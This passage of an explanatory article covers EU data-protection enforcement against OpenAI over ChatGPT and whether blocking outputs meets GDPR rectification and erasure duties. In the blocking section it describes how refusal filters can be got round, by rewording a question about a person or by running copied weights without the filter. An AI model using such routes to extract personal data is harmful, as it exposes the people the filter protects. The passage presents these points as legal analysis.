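The cases have moved slowly, partly because responsibility for them shifted. OpenAI had no office in the European Union until February 2024, and national regulators could investigate it independently. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that the Irish authority was expected to take the lead once the company set up a branch in Ireland.

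The Austrian regulator tried to settle the 2024 complaint that May and said it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, according to noyb's record of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In June, OpenAI replied to the complainant about access to their data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In July, the regulator issued a settlement notice and allowed two weeks to challenge it.

Italy's data protection authority went furthest, fining OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2024. Chiara (2025) lists the provisions that the authority found OpenAI had violated. They include the principle of accuracy but not Article 16 or Article 17, although *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* presents Italy's earlier suspension of ChatGPT as an application of Article 17.

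The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, and that no other European authority has published a final enforcement decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch, from November 2022 to March 2023. The fine was never a ruling on how to erase a fact from a model, and its annulment leaves companies with even less guidance.

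### What blocking an output achieves

A company can stop a model from giving an answer without changing its weights, either by instructing it to refuse or by running a filter that checks each question or reply. If the filter works, it deals with the most urgent harm of a false accusation, because users no longer read the claim. It can also prevent a model from printing long passages of a novel.

Blocking does less for rectification. A person whose date of birth the model gets wrong wants it to give the right one, and a refusal does not supply it. A filter on the person's name also blocks accurate information about them, and it can affect other people with the same name, especially if the name is common.

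For erasure, blocking meets the refusal standard at best. In the KUDA paper, Fang and colleagues exclude such methods from unlearning because the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filter. A filter on questions about Smith might also miss "Who lives at 1234 Oak Street?" A filter on replies could catch the address in any answer, but the company would have to keep the address to check for it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* raises a similar objection to methods that put the forbidden information in the prompt.

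Whether Article 17 requires more than a block depends partly on whether the weights count as personal data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 leaves this to be decided case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, through extraction or ordinary questions, is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. By that test, a model that refuses to give Smith's address but reveals it when someone rewords the question would probably still contain his personal data.
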